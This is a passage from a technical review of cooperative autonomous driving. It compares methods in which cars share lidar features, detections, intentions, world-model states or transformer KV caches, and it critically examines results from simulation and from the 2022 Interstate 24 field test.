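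The network first trains on the expert's drives, which include few of the situations that its own mistakes would lead to. In a further stage, called DAgger, the partly trained network does some of the driving. The expert records what it would have done at each moment, and these corrections are added to the training data. For each scenario, the training data came from 12 initial drives and 84 DAgger drives. A quarter of the data came from drives with a hidden vehicle on a collision course.

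### COOPERNAUT's results

The left turn is one of three scenarios. In another, the ego car has to enter the oncoming lane to overtake a truck that blocks its view of that lane. In the third, the ego car crosses an intersection while another vehicle, hidden behind a line of vehicles waiting to turn left, runs a red light. Cui and colleagues tested each method in 27 accident-prone versions of each scenario and repeated the training and testing three times.

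Cui and colleagues compared COOPERNAUT with a policy that used only the ego car's lidar, a policy that also received the other cars' raw lidar points, and an adaptation of V2VNet. V2VNet is a 2020 system in which each car sends a grid of features and the receiver combines the grids with a graph neural network. It was designed to detect objects and forecast their movements, so the team retrained a network of this kind to output driving commands. The table gives success rates and, after the slash, collision rates, both in percent.

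| Method | Overtaking | Left turn | Red light |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ego car's lidar only | 45.3 / 35.8 | 40.3 / 55.6 | 47.3 / 51.4 |
| Raw lidar from all cars | 81.9 / 11.9 | 72.8 / 26.3 | 78.6 / 17.7 |
| V2VNet-style features | 70.0 / 16.1 | 53.5 / 33.3 | 64.2 / 35.0 |
| COOPERNAUT | 90.5 / 4.5 | 80.7 / 18.1 | 80.7 / 17.7 |

Averaged over the three scenarios, success rose from 44.3 percent with the ego car's lidar alone to 84.0 percent with COOPERNAUT. Cui and colleagues report this as a 40 percent improvement, meaning percentage points. The average collision rate fell from 47.6 to 13.4 percent. The cars did this without driving much more slowly than the expert. Weighting each success by the expert's completion time divided by the car's lowered the success rate by only 2 to 5 points.

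The benefit of sharing is much larger than the variation between runs, at least in the overtaking and left-turn scenarios. Comparisons between sharing methods are less certain. In the red-light scenario, COOPERNAUT's success rate was 2.1 points higher than that of raw lidar sharing, but the standard deviations were 7.6 and 11.8 points.

Compressed features did better than the raw data they came from, possibly because the researchers limited the merged raw input to 4,096 points to fit it into a graphics processor's memory. They also suggest that learned features tolerate small errors in the cars' positions better than raw points do.

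The ego-only policy is probably a weak baseline because it learned to imitate an expert that could see the hidden vehicle. The expert went ahead in some training drives and braked in others, although the ego car's lidar showed much the same scene. Imitating both produces a compromise between them, whereas the best response to an unseen danger may be to wait or creep forward. Cui and colleagues observed that this policy commonly failed by driving straight ahead towards its target. A policy trained with reinforcement learning to drive with limited sight might crash less, though it would take longer.

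In denser traffic, the ego-only policy drove more slowly and reacted better to emergencies. The sharing methods gained little from the extra senders, which Cui and colleagues attribute to the more random mix of messages from changing neighbours. In the left turn, COOPERNAUT still had a success rate over 30 percent higher at every traffic density.

### What COOPERNAUT assumes

Converting between frames requires accurate positions and headings for both cars. The simulator includes slight errors, but Cui and colleagues note that real errors can reach a metre or more without a high-definition map. The position error caused by a wrong heading grows with distance. A sender whose heading is off by 2 degrees misplaces a vehicle 60 metres away by 2.1 metres, which is more than half the width of a typical lane. The ego car might then place an approaching vehicle in the wrong lane.

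When more than three cars are sending, the ego car uses messages from three chosen at random. If ten cars are in range and only one has seen the approaching vehicle, the ego car has a 30 percent chance of including that car. With a new draw for every sweep and no memory, it would drive without the warning 70 percent of the time. AutoCast's test of visibility and relevance would select the useful sender, but the cars would first have to exchange planned paths.

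The expert's target speed is also only 20 kilometres an hour, at which hard braking stops a car in just over 2 metres, so even a late warning can prevent a crash. Each of the three scenarios has its own trained network. The radio model leaves out transmission delay.

### Closed-loop results from 2026

Later systems drive longer routes with a wider mix of situations. V2Xverse, a test platform built on CARLA, lets a car receive data from roadside units as well as other vehicles. In the comparisons below, *Defer to Plan* (2026) has the highest V2Xverse score among methods that share features. It filters out background features irrelevant to planning and uses specialised modules for different manoeuvres. In its V2Xverse results, which follow, the error is the average distance between a method's planned path and the path in recorded data, and the infraction multiplier is 1 for a drive without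 infractions.

| Method | What is shared | Error on recorded data | Route completion (%) | Infraction multiplier | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCP | Nothing | not given | 62.14 | 0.81 | 47.48 |
| Late fusion | Detected objects | not given | 90.72 | 0.57 | 52.40 |
| V2X-ViT | Features | 0.629 | 91.98 | 0.42 | 39.35 |
| CoopDet3D | Features | 0.623 | 88.12 | 0.71 | 63.04 |
| CoDriving | Features | 0.619 | 92.34 | 0.82 | 77.15 |
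| Defer to Plan | Features | 0.598 | 91.05 | 0.88 | 79.72 |

Sharing features does not guarantee good driving. V2X-ViT, which was designed for perception, completed almost as much of its routes as CoDriving, but it committed so many infractions that it got a lower driving score than a car that received no messages. The systems with the best scores shape the shared features for planning.

A system that shares only detected objects has since outperformed CoDriving on the same platform. Li, Que and colleagues (2026), in *CoSel*, keep shared information out of the driving network altogether. The network plans from the ego car's own cameras and produces a set of candidate paths with different speeds. Another network takes detections from the ego car, roadside units and other cars and predicts where everything will move. CoSel then chooses

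c* = the candidate closest to the planner's choice, subject to Pr(c is safe | E) ≥ 1 − δ,

where E is the pooled evidence and δ is the permitted risk. The probability that a candidate is safe is a product with one factor per object:

(1 − e) + e × (probability that the object's future path causes no collision).

Here e is the probability that the object exists. Suppose a roadside unit reports an approaching vehicle with e = 0.9, and the predicted futures in which that vehicle hits the turning ego car have a total probability of 0.7. The factor is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.37. Turning now is far too risky, so CoSel picks the nearest safe candidate, which may be the same path at a lower speed. An investigator can trace the change to the reported vehicle and the unit that reported it.

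On 85 routes, the planner alone had a driving score of 57.6. Checking its candidates against the ego car's own detections raised this to 62.9, and adding the roadside unit's detections raised it to 70.7. Sharing accounts for 7.8 of the 13.1 points gained, and the safety check for the rest. CoDriving scored 59.1 in this comparison and had three times as many collisions per kilometre as CoSel, but it scored 77.15 in *Defer to Plan* on the same platform. Because of this 18-point gap, the scores of Defer to Plan and CoSel cannot be ranked against each other.

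To test whether the systems could rely on shared information when they needed it, Li and colleagues removed all pedestrians from the ego car's sensor data in 72 scenarios. CoSel's collisions rose from 17 to 19, while CoDriving's rose from 19 to 32. The planner without messages collided in 50 scenarios, so CoDriving benefited from the messages it received, but not enough to make up for the missing sensor data.

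The researchers trace this to such policies' training data. In the V2Xverse training drives, the ego car could see 97.7 percent of the 7,158 things that made the expert brake. None of the 7,158 was a road user ahead that only a roadside unit could see. As in the hidden-car example, a message matters only when it changes the action, and these drives contain almost no such moments, so a policy can imitate the drives nearly perfectly while ignoring its messages. COOPERNAUT avoided this problem by training on many drives with a hidden vehicle.

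CoSel avoids this problem by training the prediction network on edited data. If both the ego car and another source detected a pedestrian, the researchers delete the ego car's detection. The pedestrian's recorded movements remain a valid training target, so the network learns to predict the movements of pedestrians that only the other source detected. The stress test closely resembles this training, which favours CoSel. Still, the results suggest that the benefits of better coverage depend at least as much on training with hidden dangers as on whether cars send features or objects.

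### Does better detection make driving safer?

Much of the research on sharing features has measured how accurately a car detects objects in recorded data, and these results are only a weak guide to safety.

*MDrive* (Coscoy, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests cooperating cars in closed-loop simulation. According to *CoVLM-Bench* (2026), *MDrive* found that stronger cooperative perception does not necessarily improve planning. The survey *Multi-Agent Embodied Autonomous Driving (MAEAD)* (2026) considers *MDrive*'s failure analysis valuable because it separates gains in perception from gains in planning.

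Errors in planned paths have the same weakness. In the V2Xverse table, CoDriving's error is only 1.6 percent lower than V2X-ViT's, but its driving score is almost twice as high. Defer to Plan lowers the error by another 3.4 percent but raises the driving score by less than 3 points. The methods rank in the same order on both measures, but the size of an improvement on one is little help in predicting its size on the other.

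The hidden-car example suggests why. A detection score counts every object, including many that the ego car can already see or that are irrelevant to its path. A system can gain several points by detecting parked cars more reliably and still miss the hidden car. Better detection of the hidden car helps only if the report is reliable enough to act on and the policy has learned to respond to it.

*Roadside-Cooperative Autonomous Driving* (2026) argues that tests on recorded data also cannot measure benefits that appear only when the car interacts with traffic, such as braking in time after a roadside unit reports a hidden pedestrian. *V2X-WAM* (2026) improves planning accuracy and safety measures on a large set of real recordings from vehicles and roadside sensors. It leaves closed-loop tests to future work, so these gains make better driving plausible but do not demonstrate it.

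Evidence from real cars is scarce. *CooperDrive* (2026) describes the benefits of cooperative perception for driving decisions as "largely unverified" before its own tests. In those tests, real vehicles shared detected objects and anticipated hazards earlier while keeping their existing planning software. The result supports sharing detected objects, but not specifically hidden states.

### A hundred cars on Interstate 24

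The largest road test of learned controllers with information from beyond their cars' own sensors took place in November 2022, when the CIRCLES consortium of universities and carmakers put 100 cars into morning traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville, Tennessee. The aim was to smooth out stop-and-go waves, which form in dense traffic when one driver brakes a little, the next brakes harder, and cars further back come to a stop, although nothing blocks the road. A car that has information about slow traffic ahead can ease off early and leave a larger gap, so that it and the cars behind it do not have to stop.

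*Traffic Control via Connected and Automated Vehicles* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2024) describes a system with two layers. A server, the Speed Planner, estimated traffic speeds along the highway and calculated a target speed for each stretch. Each car downloaded its target over the cellular network and set its own speed. Human drivers steered and could switch the system off.

The server combined two sources of data. INRIX, a commercial service, supplied average speeds for stretches of road about half a mile long, updated every minute but roughly three minutes old. The test cars reported their speed and position every second with negligible delay, which let the server correct for the age of the INRIX data and describe traffic in finer detail.

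Nearly all the cars used a controller trained by reinforcement learning. It had five inputs: the car's speed, the target speed from the server, whether the sensors detected a vehicle ahead, and the current speed and gap settings of the factory cruise control. It chose new values for the two settings, and a small computer entered them by imitating presses of the steering-wheel buttons. The cruise control handled the braking. The controller could not read the exact distance to the vehicle ahead, and the server's target speed was its only information about traffic beyond that vehicle.

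Training used a simulator that replayed 8.8 hours of driving recorded on the same highway. The reward penalised acceleration, departures from the target speed, fuel use by the group of simulated vehicles, and gaps that were too short or too long. Fixed limits kept the requested speed between 15 miles an hour below the car's recent average and 5 above it. The cars communicated only with the server, not with one another, according to *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening* (Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues, 2024).

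To measure the effect on everyone's driving, the researchers used 276 roadside cameras that tracked all vehicles along four miles of highway. They estimated fuel use from the vehicles' movements for each 200-metre stretch of road in each 10-second interval. The share of time the controllers were active rose from 38 percent on November 16 to 78 percent on November 17, because drivers were more comfortable with the system and traffic information reached the cars more reliably.

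The waves did not disappear, and the researchers had not expected them to with so few controlled cars. Lee and colleagues describe episodes that suggest the cars helped. One wave weakened as two active cars passed through it, grew as four inactive cars passed through, and weakened again with the next active cars. A large area of high fuel use on November 16 coincided with a cluster of inactive cars, and no area of similar size appeared the next day. They conclude only that the cars "may still have had some positive contribution". Traffic differs from day to day, and the researchers could not compare the results with the same traffic without the controllers.

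*Traffic smoothing using explicit local controllers* (Hayat, Alanqary and colleagues, 2023) reports a clearer local effect from the same experiment, in which a single car in one of four lanes reduced the variation in speed among the vehicles around it. Estimates of the energy saved are less certain. *Cooperative Driving for Speed Harmonization in Mixed-Traffic Environments* (2023), which describes the strategy behind the Speed Planner, reports average savings of over 15 percent in simulated congestion with 4 percent of cars automated. *Scaling Up Reinforcement Learning for Traffic Smoothing* (2025) reports field-test savings of 15 to 20 percent for traffic around the controlled cars, rather than for all traffic.

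The test extended the cars' coverage by kilometres without any shared hidden states. The cars sent their speeds and positions, and the server returned target speeds. Every number had a fixed meaning, so the same server could work with Nissan, Toyota and Cadillac models that had different sensors and controllers. A hidden state would have added little, because the average speed on a half-mile stretch already summarises what a car needs to know about a distant jam. That average also stays useful for minutes, whereas a report about the hidden car in the left turn is out of date within seconds.

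## Coordinating actions by sharing intentions

Car A is on a highway ramp, and car B is beside it in the lane that A has to enter. Each car has exact measurements of the other's position and speed. A can move in ahead of B or drop behind it, and B can slow down or hold its speed. The merge works if A moves in while B slows, or if A drops behind while B holds its speed. If A moves in and B holds its speed, they collide. If both slow down, they are still side by side, with less of the ramp left.

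Each car's best choice depends on what the other car is about to do, so better sensors would not help. Human drivers use turn signals to show what they plan to do, and driving policies can send intention messages for the same purpose. The message may contain waypoints, which are points the car plans to drive through, or the probabilities that its policy gives to each possible action.

A probability is useful here because A doesn't need to be certain that B will slow. Suppose a successful merge is worth 1, a collision −5 and dropping behind 0. If B slows with probability p, moving in is worth p − 5(1 − p) on average, which is positive only when p is above 5/6. A should move in if B's message gives slowing a probability of 0.9, but not if it gives 0.7. If a collision were worth −1 instead, moving in would be worthwhile on average whenever p was above 1/2.

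### Separating plans from positions

In many experiments, cars lack both the positions and the plans of other cars, so messages could help by supplying either. In the traffic junction task, Sukhbaatar and colleagues found that communication helped more as the cars' field of view shrank, so part of the benefit probably came from making up for what the cars could not see.

*Communication in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Kim, Park and Sung, 2021) changed the task so that every car observes the positions of all cars but not their routes. Each car uses learned models to predict what the others will do and what it will observe next, and chooses its next action with its own policy. It chains these predictions into an imagined trajectory of five steps, including the present one, and compresses the trajectory into a message of three numbers.

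These cars earned more reward than cars using DIAL or TarMAC, whose three-number messages encode only past and present observations. Cars that sent their current observation and action did about as well as cars that sent nothing, which Kim and colleagues attribute to the messages arriving one time step later.

In a pursuit game, agents that shared their intentions did better than agents that received their own imagined trajectories as an extra input but no messages. This suggests that the benefit of sharing intentions didn't come from predicting the future alone. The agents that shared intentions also changed the content of their messages depending on how much they could see. The most distant imagined step made up 20 percent of the message's weight when they could see everything, compared with 14 percent when their view was limited.

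### IntNet, step by step

IntNet applies the same idea to cars with more realistic movement and sensors. Before each action, the cars exchange messages twice.

1. Encode: each car turns its observation into a vector.
2. Send: the car transmits this vector with its last action distribution, the probabilities its policy gave to each of its five possible actions. Parada and colleagues call this distribution a policy fingerprint.
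3. Pool: each receiver combines the incoming messages by graph attention.
4. Predict: a separate network predicts the car's next observation. The policy then computes the action distribution it would have in that situation. The car repeats this once more, starting from the predicted observation.
5. Send again: the car transmits the two predicted action distributions.
6. Act: a second round of graph attention combines the predictions, and the policy chooses an action.

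If ôᵢ is car i's predicted observation, g is the prediction network and p₋ᵢ stands for the other cars' action distributions, the fourth step computes

ôᵢᵗ⁺¹ = g(oᵢᵗ, p₋ᵢᵗ⁻¹) and ôᵢᵗ⁺² = g(ôᵢᵗ⁺¹, p₋ᵢᵗ⁺¹).

The second prediction depends on the first and on predictions of what the other cars will do, so errors can build up and spread between cars. This may be why, in tests of the merging scenario with horizons of one to six steps, success fell beyond two steps.

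The prediction network learns by comparing its predictions with what the car observes next. It trains alongside the policy, without pretraining. Before each exchange, a scheduler selects which pairs of cars should communicate.

The cars' sensors reach further than their radios, so a receiver can detect every sender unless something blocks its view. Even when the receiver can detect the sender, a message can still add the sender's plans and what its sensors detect.

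### Arrival rates with and without intentions

The table gives the percentage of test episodes in which all connected cars reached their destinations.

| Method | Highway | Intersection | Lane merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| No communication | 62.6 ± 3.6 | 65.3 ± 8.4 | 10.3 ± 6.4 |
| IC3Net | 59.5 ± 6.1 | 70.7 ± 6.3 | 10.5 ± 8.3 |
| CommNet | 64.1 ± 8.4 | 41.0 ± 8.2 | 26.3 ± 7.6 |
| MAGIC | 77.6 ± 8.1 | 75.4 ± 6.7 | 66.1 ± 10.1 |
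| IntNet | 97.1 ± 2.6 | 89.7 ± 5.9 | 93.2 ± 9.9 |

The differences were largest in the lane merge, which according to Parada and colleagues requires the most cooperation. They observed that the other methods often learned to drive faster but less safely in this scenario. The reward may have encouraged this, because a collision was weighted −5 on the highway and at the intersection but only −1 in the merge, where arriving was worth 1. As in the opening example, a lower collision penalty makes it worthwhile to move in at a higher risk.

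At the intersection, CommNet did worse than no communication. A policy can in principle ignore its messages, so this suggests that training failed, although the researchers don't identify the cause. Some failed episodes may have been cars hesitating too long rather than crashing, because the four cars had only 15 time steps to arrive.

On the highway, neither CommNet nor IC3Net differed clearly from cars that did not communicate. Averaging hidden states thus helped in one scenario, hurt in another and made little difference in the third.

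IntNet outperforms MAGIC, which also uses graph attention, by 27 percentage points in the merge, 20 on the highway and 14 at the intersection. This gap is the best available estimate of what intentions add. However, IntNet also sends the last action distribution and trains a prediction network, and the researchers did not test it without the predicted intentions. Kim and colleagues' test suggests that sharing predictions matters more than making them, but it used a different system and a game without roads.

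IntNet had a lower collision rate than IC3Net, and the gap grew as the number of cars at the intersection rose from 2 to 10. With ten cars, the rates were 5.2 ± 5.1 percent for IntNet and 15.4 ± 7.4 percent for IC3Net, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

The scheduler reduced the graph density, the share of possible links that the cars used, from 1.0 to 0.41. With four cars, that is about 5 of 12 one-way links. The success rate was 88.2 percent with the scheduler and 86.3 percent without it, but this difference is well within the variation. The cars used many links as they approached the intersection and few once most of them had left. Using fewer links does not necessarily reduce airtime on a broadcast radio, because a car has to transmit even if only one other car needs its message.

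The main tests had three or four learning cars, and each result comes from three training runs. The paper is inconsistent about whether the intersection also had human-driven cars. The text describes none, but the list of settings includes two. Parada and colleagues leave delay and packet loss to future work. Delay could matter more for IntNet than for a system with one exchange of messages, because IntNet's second set of messages depends on the first.

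### CALL: a world model's state and planned waypoints

CALL, introduced in *Ego-centric Learning of Communicative World Models for Autonomous Driving* (Wang, Gao and Zhang, 2025), combines a hidden state with a plain statement of where the car intends to go. It is built on DreamerV3, which trains a policy largely on experience generated by a world model. Each car has its own reward, whereas IntNet's cars share one.

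Each car's input is a small overhead picture of the surrounding road. An encoder compresses the picture into a set of codes, and a recurrent network maintains a hidden state of 2,048 numbers. The world model uses the codes and hidden state to predict the next codes and the reward, and can continue from its own predictions for many steps. The policy learns to choose acceleration and steering that lead to high predicted rewards along the planned route.

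Cars in range of each other share their codes, hidden states and waypoints. Because all the cars have the same networks, the receiver can decode another car's hidden state into a picture. It adds the vehicles in that picture, and the other car's waypoints, to its own overhead view. CALL therefore uses hidden states as compressed pictures, which the receiver combines on a common map, rather than averaging them as CommNet does. For cars with different networks, Wang and colleagues suggest sending the pictures themselves.

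Each car also compares its recent predictions with what happened, and extends its communication range by 5 metres if the error exceeds a threshold. Otherwise the range stays the same, and the published rule has no step that reduces it. If B brakes unexpectedly because of a vehicle that A cannot see, A's predictions become less accurate, so A starts to receive messages from cars further away. Because the range grows only after a prediction has failed, these messages may come too late to help A with the first unexpected event.

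The cars performed well over a wide range of thresholds. With a very low threshold, they communicated with almost all the other cars and did worse, and with an extremely high one, they did not communicate at all.

### What CALL's error bound says and assumes

Wang and colleagues prove an upper limit on the world model's prediction error. With a chosen probability, the error a given number of steps ahead is no larger than a sum of contributions from three sources:

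- how poorly the network generalises from its training data,
- how much the car's current hidden state differs from the one it would have with the missing information, and
- how much the learned rules for what happens next differ from the real ones, including changes in other cars' behaviour.

The limit rises with every step, and it can rise exponentially if the network amplifies errors. Sharing hidden states is meant to reduce the second source, and sharing waypoints the third. A further result is that, if the prediction error is small enough, a car with only the shared information can expect nearly as much reward as one with all the information in the system.

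The proof assumes that actions and network weights stay within fixed limits. It also assumes that the training examples are independent, although successive moments of a drive are closely related, and that they come from the same kind of traffic as the tests. The link to reward requires that a small change in the situation causes only a proportionally small change in the policy's action and in the reward. A penalty that applies only on contact would break this condition, because a few centimetres can separate a near miss from a crash.

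The theorem assumes that messages reduce the errors, but does not prove it, and shows how much the limit falls as a result. The limit is also loose, because the second and third contributions are multiplied by 20 for it to hold with 95 percent probability. The theorem gives a reason to share both present states and plans, but only experiments can show how much sharing either one helps.

### CALL's results

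The tests used the CARLA simulator with 150 vehicles and, in a harder version, 230, which the appendix gives as 250. Sharing made the world model's predictions more accurate at every distance into the future:

| Steps ahead | Accuracy without sharing (%) | Accuracy with CALL (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 75 | 87 |
| 30 | 63 | 80 |
| 60 | 58 | 72 |

The total reward was about twice as high with CALL as with a car's own observations alone, and also about twice as high as with a version that shared hidden states but not waypoints. Waypoints therefore seem to account for much of the improvement. Wang and colleagues do show a gain from hidden states alone, but these ratios are too approximate to reflect it.

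CALL also learned faster than a policy that received all available observations. It reached a total reward of about 200 after 120,000 training steps, while the other policy took 180,000 steps. The researchers suggest that full observation includes irrelevant information that slows learning. The two earned similar rewards in a later evaluation.

A separate test measured the percentage of planned waypoints that the car reached and the percentage of time steps with a collision:

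| Information | Waypoints reached (%) | Steps with a collision (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Hidden states only | 52 | 0.63 |
| Full observation | 80 | 0.59 |
| CALL: hidden states and waypoints | 87 | 0.28 |

According to a note in the appendix, the shaded bands in the learning curves come from smoothing. The paper doesn't report how much results vary between independent training runs, so the large differences are more convincing than the seven-point gap between CALL and full observation.

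### When both cars change their plans

A plan that was accurate when a car shared it can become wrong because another car responds to it. Suppose cars A and B both announce that they will go first. Each receives the other's message and decides to yield, so both slow down. If they then announce that they are yielding, both may decide to go.

*Multi-Agent Intention Sharing via Leader-Follower Forest* calls this mismatch between announced intentions and final decisions "message deceiving". Its method learns an order among the agents and sends intentions only from leaders to followers. If B leads, it announces its plan and keeps to it, and A adapts. This resolves the conflict in the merge, but B has to commit without knowing A's plan, even if it would be better for B to yield.

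Agents can also exchange intentions repeatedly. In *Intention Propagation for Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (Qu et al., 2020), each agent makes an initial decision, tells its neighbours, revises the decision and announces it again. Qu and colleagues prove that this process converges to an approximation of the team's joint policy. Each round takes time, so cars in a merge may have to act before the process converges. IntNet's second exchange allows only one such revision.

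### When a plain plan may be enough

The results so far do not show that pooling hidden states generally improves coordination. Pooling can help if the sender's hidden state reflects what the car will do, the pooling rule preserves that information, and the receiver has learned to respond to it in time. But if the cars can already see each other and lack only each other's plans, sharing waypoints may be enough, and waypoints have the same meaning for cars from different makers.

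Molina-Masegosa, Avedisov and colleagues (2025), in *Importance of Intent-Sharing for V2X-based Maneuver Coordination*, tested sharing plain plans without learned messages. Their simulated highway had three lanes in each direction. A car that wanted to change lanes asked a car in the next lane to make room by braking at 2 metres per second squared for one second and then holding its new speed. After five seconds, this added 9 metres to the gap. The first car made the request only if it predicted that the lane change would work.

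In one version, cars predicted that nearby vehicles would keep their current speeds. In the other, they had almost exact knowledge of where vehicles up to 500 metres ahead would go. Success rates for the lane changes, in percent, were:

| Vehicles per kilometre of lane | Obstacle | Constant-speed prediction | Shared plans |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | No | 57.3 | 85.2 |
| 25 | No | 41.0 | 79.1 |
| 15 | Yes | 55.3 | 84.6 |
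| 25 | Yes | 47.3 | 78.9 |

Most of the gain came from fewer failed attempts. In the denser traffic without an obstacle, failures fell from 5.2 to 1.6 per vehicle per hour, while successes rose from 5.1 to 6.2. A failure here usually means an abandoned lane change rather than a crash.

The comparison is biased towards shared plans, because the simulator calculated other vehicles' future paths with the same formulas that moved them. Real plans would be less accurate. The version with shared plans also covered many more vehicles, which may explain part of the gain.

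Vehicle standards already allow for such messages. According to Molina-Masegosa and colleagues, SAE includes planned trajectories as an optional part of its manoeuvre coordination message, and ETSI was discussing including them in its own. ETSI has also made a future trajectory an optional part of the cooperative awareness message, to be sent about once a second.

A receiving policy can use explicit plans without decoding a hidden state. In *Spatial Intention Maps for Multi-Agent Mobile Manipulation*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2021) drew each robot's intention on an overhead map that the other robots received with their visual observations. This improved coordination. CALL's waypoints work similarly.

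Action distributions are another compact alternative. *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning for Networked System Control* (Chu, Chinchali and Katti, 2020) compared them with hidden states in a simulated line of eight vehicles. Every tenth of a second, each vehicle's policy chose one of four settings for a standard car-following formula. The vehicles had to close a large gap in one task and slow down together in the other. The researchers also tested policies that control traffic signals. Scores closer to zero are better.

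| Shared from the policy | Close a gap | Slow down | Signals, grid | Signals, Monaco |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (IA2C) | −261.7 | −2,209 | −160.2 | −369.7 |
| Action distributions (FPrint) | −57.8 | −697.9 | −155.9 | −359.4 |
| Hidden states, averaged (CommNet) | −95.6 | −950.8 | −165.1 | −263.0 |
| Hidden states and action distributions (NeurComm) | −94.6 | −934.7 | −136.1 | −226.3 |

For the vehicles, sharing four probabilities worked better than sharing the same probabilities plus a hidden state of 64 numbers. For the traffic signals, which changed at most every five seconds and depended on conditions across a whole network, sharing both hidden states and action distributions worked best. Chu and colleagues suggest that delayed information may help little in simple tasks that require fast reactions. A single collision adds a large penalty to the driving scores, so the differences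 between them may partly reflect a few crashes.

Hidden states could still have an advantage when a plan depends on what others do. B's waypoints may show that it will hold its speed, but not whether it would brake if A moved in. B's hidden state might contain this information if it was useful in training. A plain message could also give one set of waypoints for each case, but the number of cases grows quickly with the number of cars.

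Comparisons between learned messages and plans can also involve messages of unequal size. *Communicating Plans, Not Percepts* (Hill, Koh and Jishnuanandh, 2025) tested two agents that had to find two separate goals on a grid. Agents that sent a compressed imagined plan succeeded in 99.9 percent of runs on a 10 by 10 grid and 96.5 percent on a 15 by 15 grid. With a message learned from reward alone, the rates were 30.8 and 12.2 percent. But that message was a single bit, while the plan message had eight symbols with eight possible values each, or 24 bits. With nearly all the larger learned messages tested, the success rate was below 1 percent.

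None of these studies compares plain waypoints with hidden states under equal conditions. A fair comparison would train the same cars in the same merge with no messages, waypoints only, hidden states only, and both. It would also give every message the same size limit and delay, and repeat the training several times. CALL comes closest, with a learning curve for cars that combine their own observations with waypoints. That curve shows a large benefit from waypoints, but the table of test results omits this version, so it is unclear how much hidden states add beyond waypoints. This matters for the radio link because one CALL hidden state takes up as much space as about 4,700 waypoints.

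## When another car's hidden state distorts a car's decision

Unlike a waypoint, a hidden state mixes the sender's plans with what it has sensed, so a receiver may act on the sender's situation instead of its own. Suppose a cyclist far from the ego car's path rides out in front of the third car on the side street. The third car's hidden state now encodes both the cyclist and a strong tendency to brake. The ego car should complete its turn, but if its policy treats that tendency as its own, it will stop in the middle of the intersection.

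Chen and colleagues report this kind of failure in CARLA, where two cars exchanged their complete KV caches. They call it agent identity confusion. In their example, a car whose own lane is clear brakes for a hazard that only the other car can see. The other car's tokens had gained disproportionate weight in the deep layers of the receiving network. Sharing is often meant to make a car brake for a hazard it cannot see, so braking is a mistake only when the hazard does not concern the receiving car.

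The paper illustrates the failure but does not report how often it happened. Li and colleagues, who developed CoSel, note that LACO's effect on individual decisions "is not examined". The evidence that the failure matters therefore comes mostly from average driving scores.

### How LACO limits what a car receives

Chen and colleagues designed LACO for vision-language-action models, which are transformers that turn camera images and written instructions into driving actions. Developers train these models to drive alone. LACO leaves their weights unchanged, so the models get no training in using messages from other cars. It works in four steps.

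1. Reason: the car runs its images and instructions through the network, which fills the KV cache. It then feeds the last layer's hidden state back in as the next input, ten times. Each pass adds keys and values to the cache, but the car produces no words.
2. Select: the car keeps the 30 percent of its original tokens that received the most attention during the ten passes, along with everything the passes added.
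3. Cut: the car sends keys and values from only the first 10 percent of layers, or about three layers in a network of 32.
4. Combine: in those layers, the receiver attends to the received keys and values alongside its own. In all deeper layers, it attends only to its own.

The first step requires converting the last layer's hidden state, because it does not resemble an ordinary input. LACO multiplies it by a fixed matrix. It computes this matrix once, from the tables the model already uses to turn words into vectors and vectors into words.

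In the second step, the score of token j is

Sⱼ = (1/T) Σₜ max Aₜₗₕⱼ,

where Aₜₗₕⱼ is the attention that the token receives in pass t from head h of layer l. The maximum is over all layers and heads, and T is the number of passes. Suppose a single head gives an image patch with a distant pedestrian a weight of 0.4, and hundreds of other heads ignore it. The patch scores 0.4 for that pass, whereas an average over the heads would be close to zero.

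Information received in the first three layers can still influence the receiver's deeper layers indirectly, because each layer works on the output of the one before. This is how a warning can change the car's action.

The reasoning passes also weaken the separation between shallow and deep information. Each pass starts from the sender's last hidden state, so even the first layer's keys and values for that pass derive from the sender's deepest layer. LACO therefore still transmits some of what the sender is about to do. Chen and colleagues intend this, since they describe the passes as a way to share intentions.

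### The evidence for cutting by depth

To decide where to cut, Chen and colleagues measured how widely each layer spreads its attention. For a layer with H heads, the attention entropy is

e = −(1/H) Σₕ Σⱼ αₕⱼ log αₕⱼ,

where αₕⱼ is the weight that head h gives to token j. Attention spread evenly over 100 tokens has an entropy of 4.6, and attention on a single token has an entropy of 0. In the driving models, entropy was high in the early layers, fell in the middle and rose again towards the end.

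The researchers interpret the early layers as attending to the whole scene, the middle layers as focusing on what matters to the car, and the late layers as combining this with the emerging action. If so, keys and values from late layers would carry the sender's decision into the layers where the receiver forms its own. But entropy measures only how widely attention is spread. It is high in both the early and late layers, so it cannot show that the early ones are safe to share and the late ones are not.

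Chen and colleagues tested depth more directly by varying the share of layers that the cars sent and keeping the other steps the same. The table gives driving scores for the two cars in each test.

| Model and car | 5% of layers | 10% | 30% | 50% | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ORION, first car | 34.04 | 35.48 | 35.70 | 34.70 | 32.46 |
| ORION, second car | 32.14 | 32.65 | 32.60 | 30.43 | 27.61 |
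| SimLingo, first car | 33.95 | 35.73 | 35.97 | 34.28 | 32.21 |
| SimLingo, second car | 28.82 | 29.22 | 30.03 | 28.53 | 26.99 |
| LMDrive, first car | 27.01 | 28.40 | 27.66 | 27.98 | 26.41 |
| LMDrive, second car | 27.89 | 30.13 | 30.85 | 28.65 | 27.26 |

Sending all layers scored 2 to 5 points lower than sending 10 percent in all six rows. This consistency is stronger evidence than any single difference, but the rows aren't fully independent because the two cars in each test shared the same runs. The difference between 10 and 30 percent could be due to chance. The paper gives no error bars, and it lists the score of ORION's second car under the same settings as 32.65 in two tables and the supplement, but 31.65 in two other tables.

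Sending all layers also gives the receiver ten times as many keys and values, so the test does not separate the effect of depth from that of quantity. Sending only a few deep layers would have separated them.

Chen and colleagues also removed parts of LACO one at a time. These are the scores for ORION's first car:

| Reasoning passes | Tokens sent | Layers sent | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
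| No | All | All | 30.05 |
| No | All | First 10% | 33.95 |
| Yes | 30% | All | 32.46 |
| Yes | All | First 10% | 36.03 |
| Yes | 30% | First 10% | 35.48 |

The depth cut alone provides 3.9 of the 5.4 points that separate the first row from the last. With the cut in place, selecting tokens made almost no difference to the score, so its main benefit is a smaller message. Selecting too strictly lowered the score, which fell to 31.05 when the cars kept only 10 percent of their tokens. More reasoning passes raised scores up to a point, after which they levelled off or fell.

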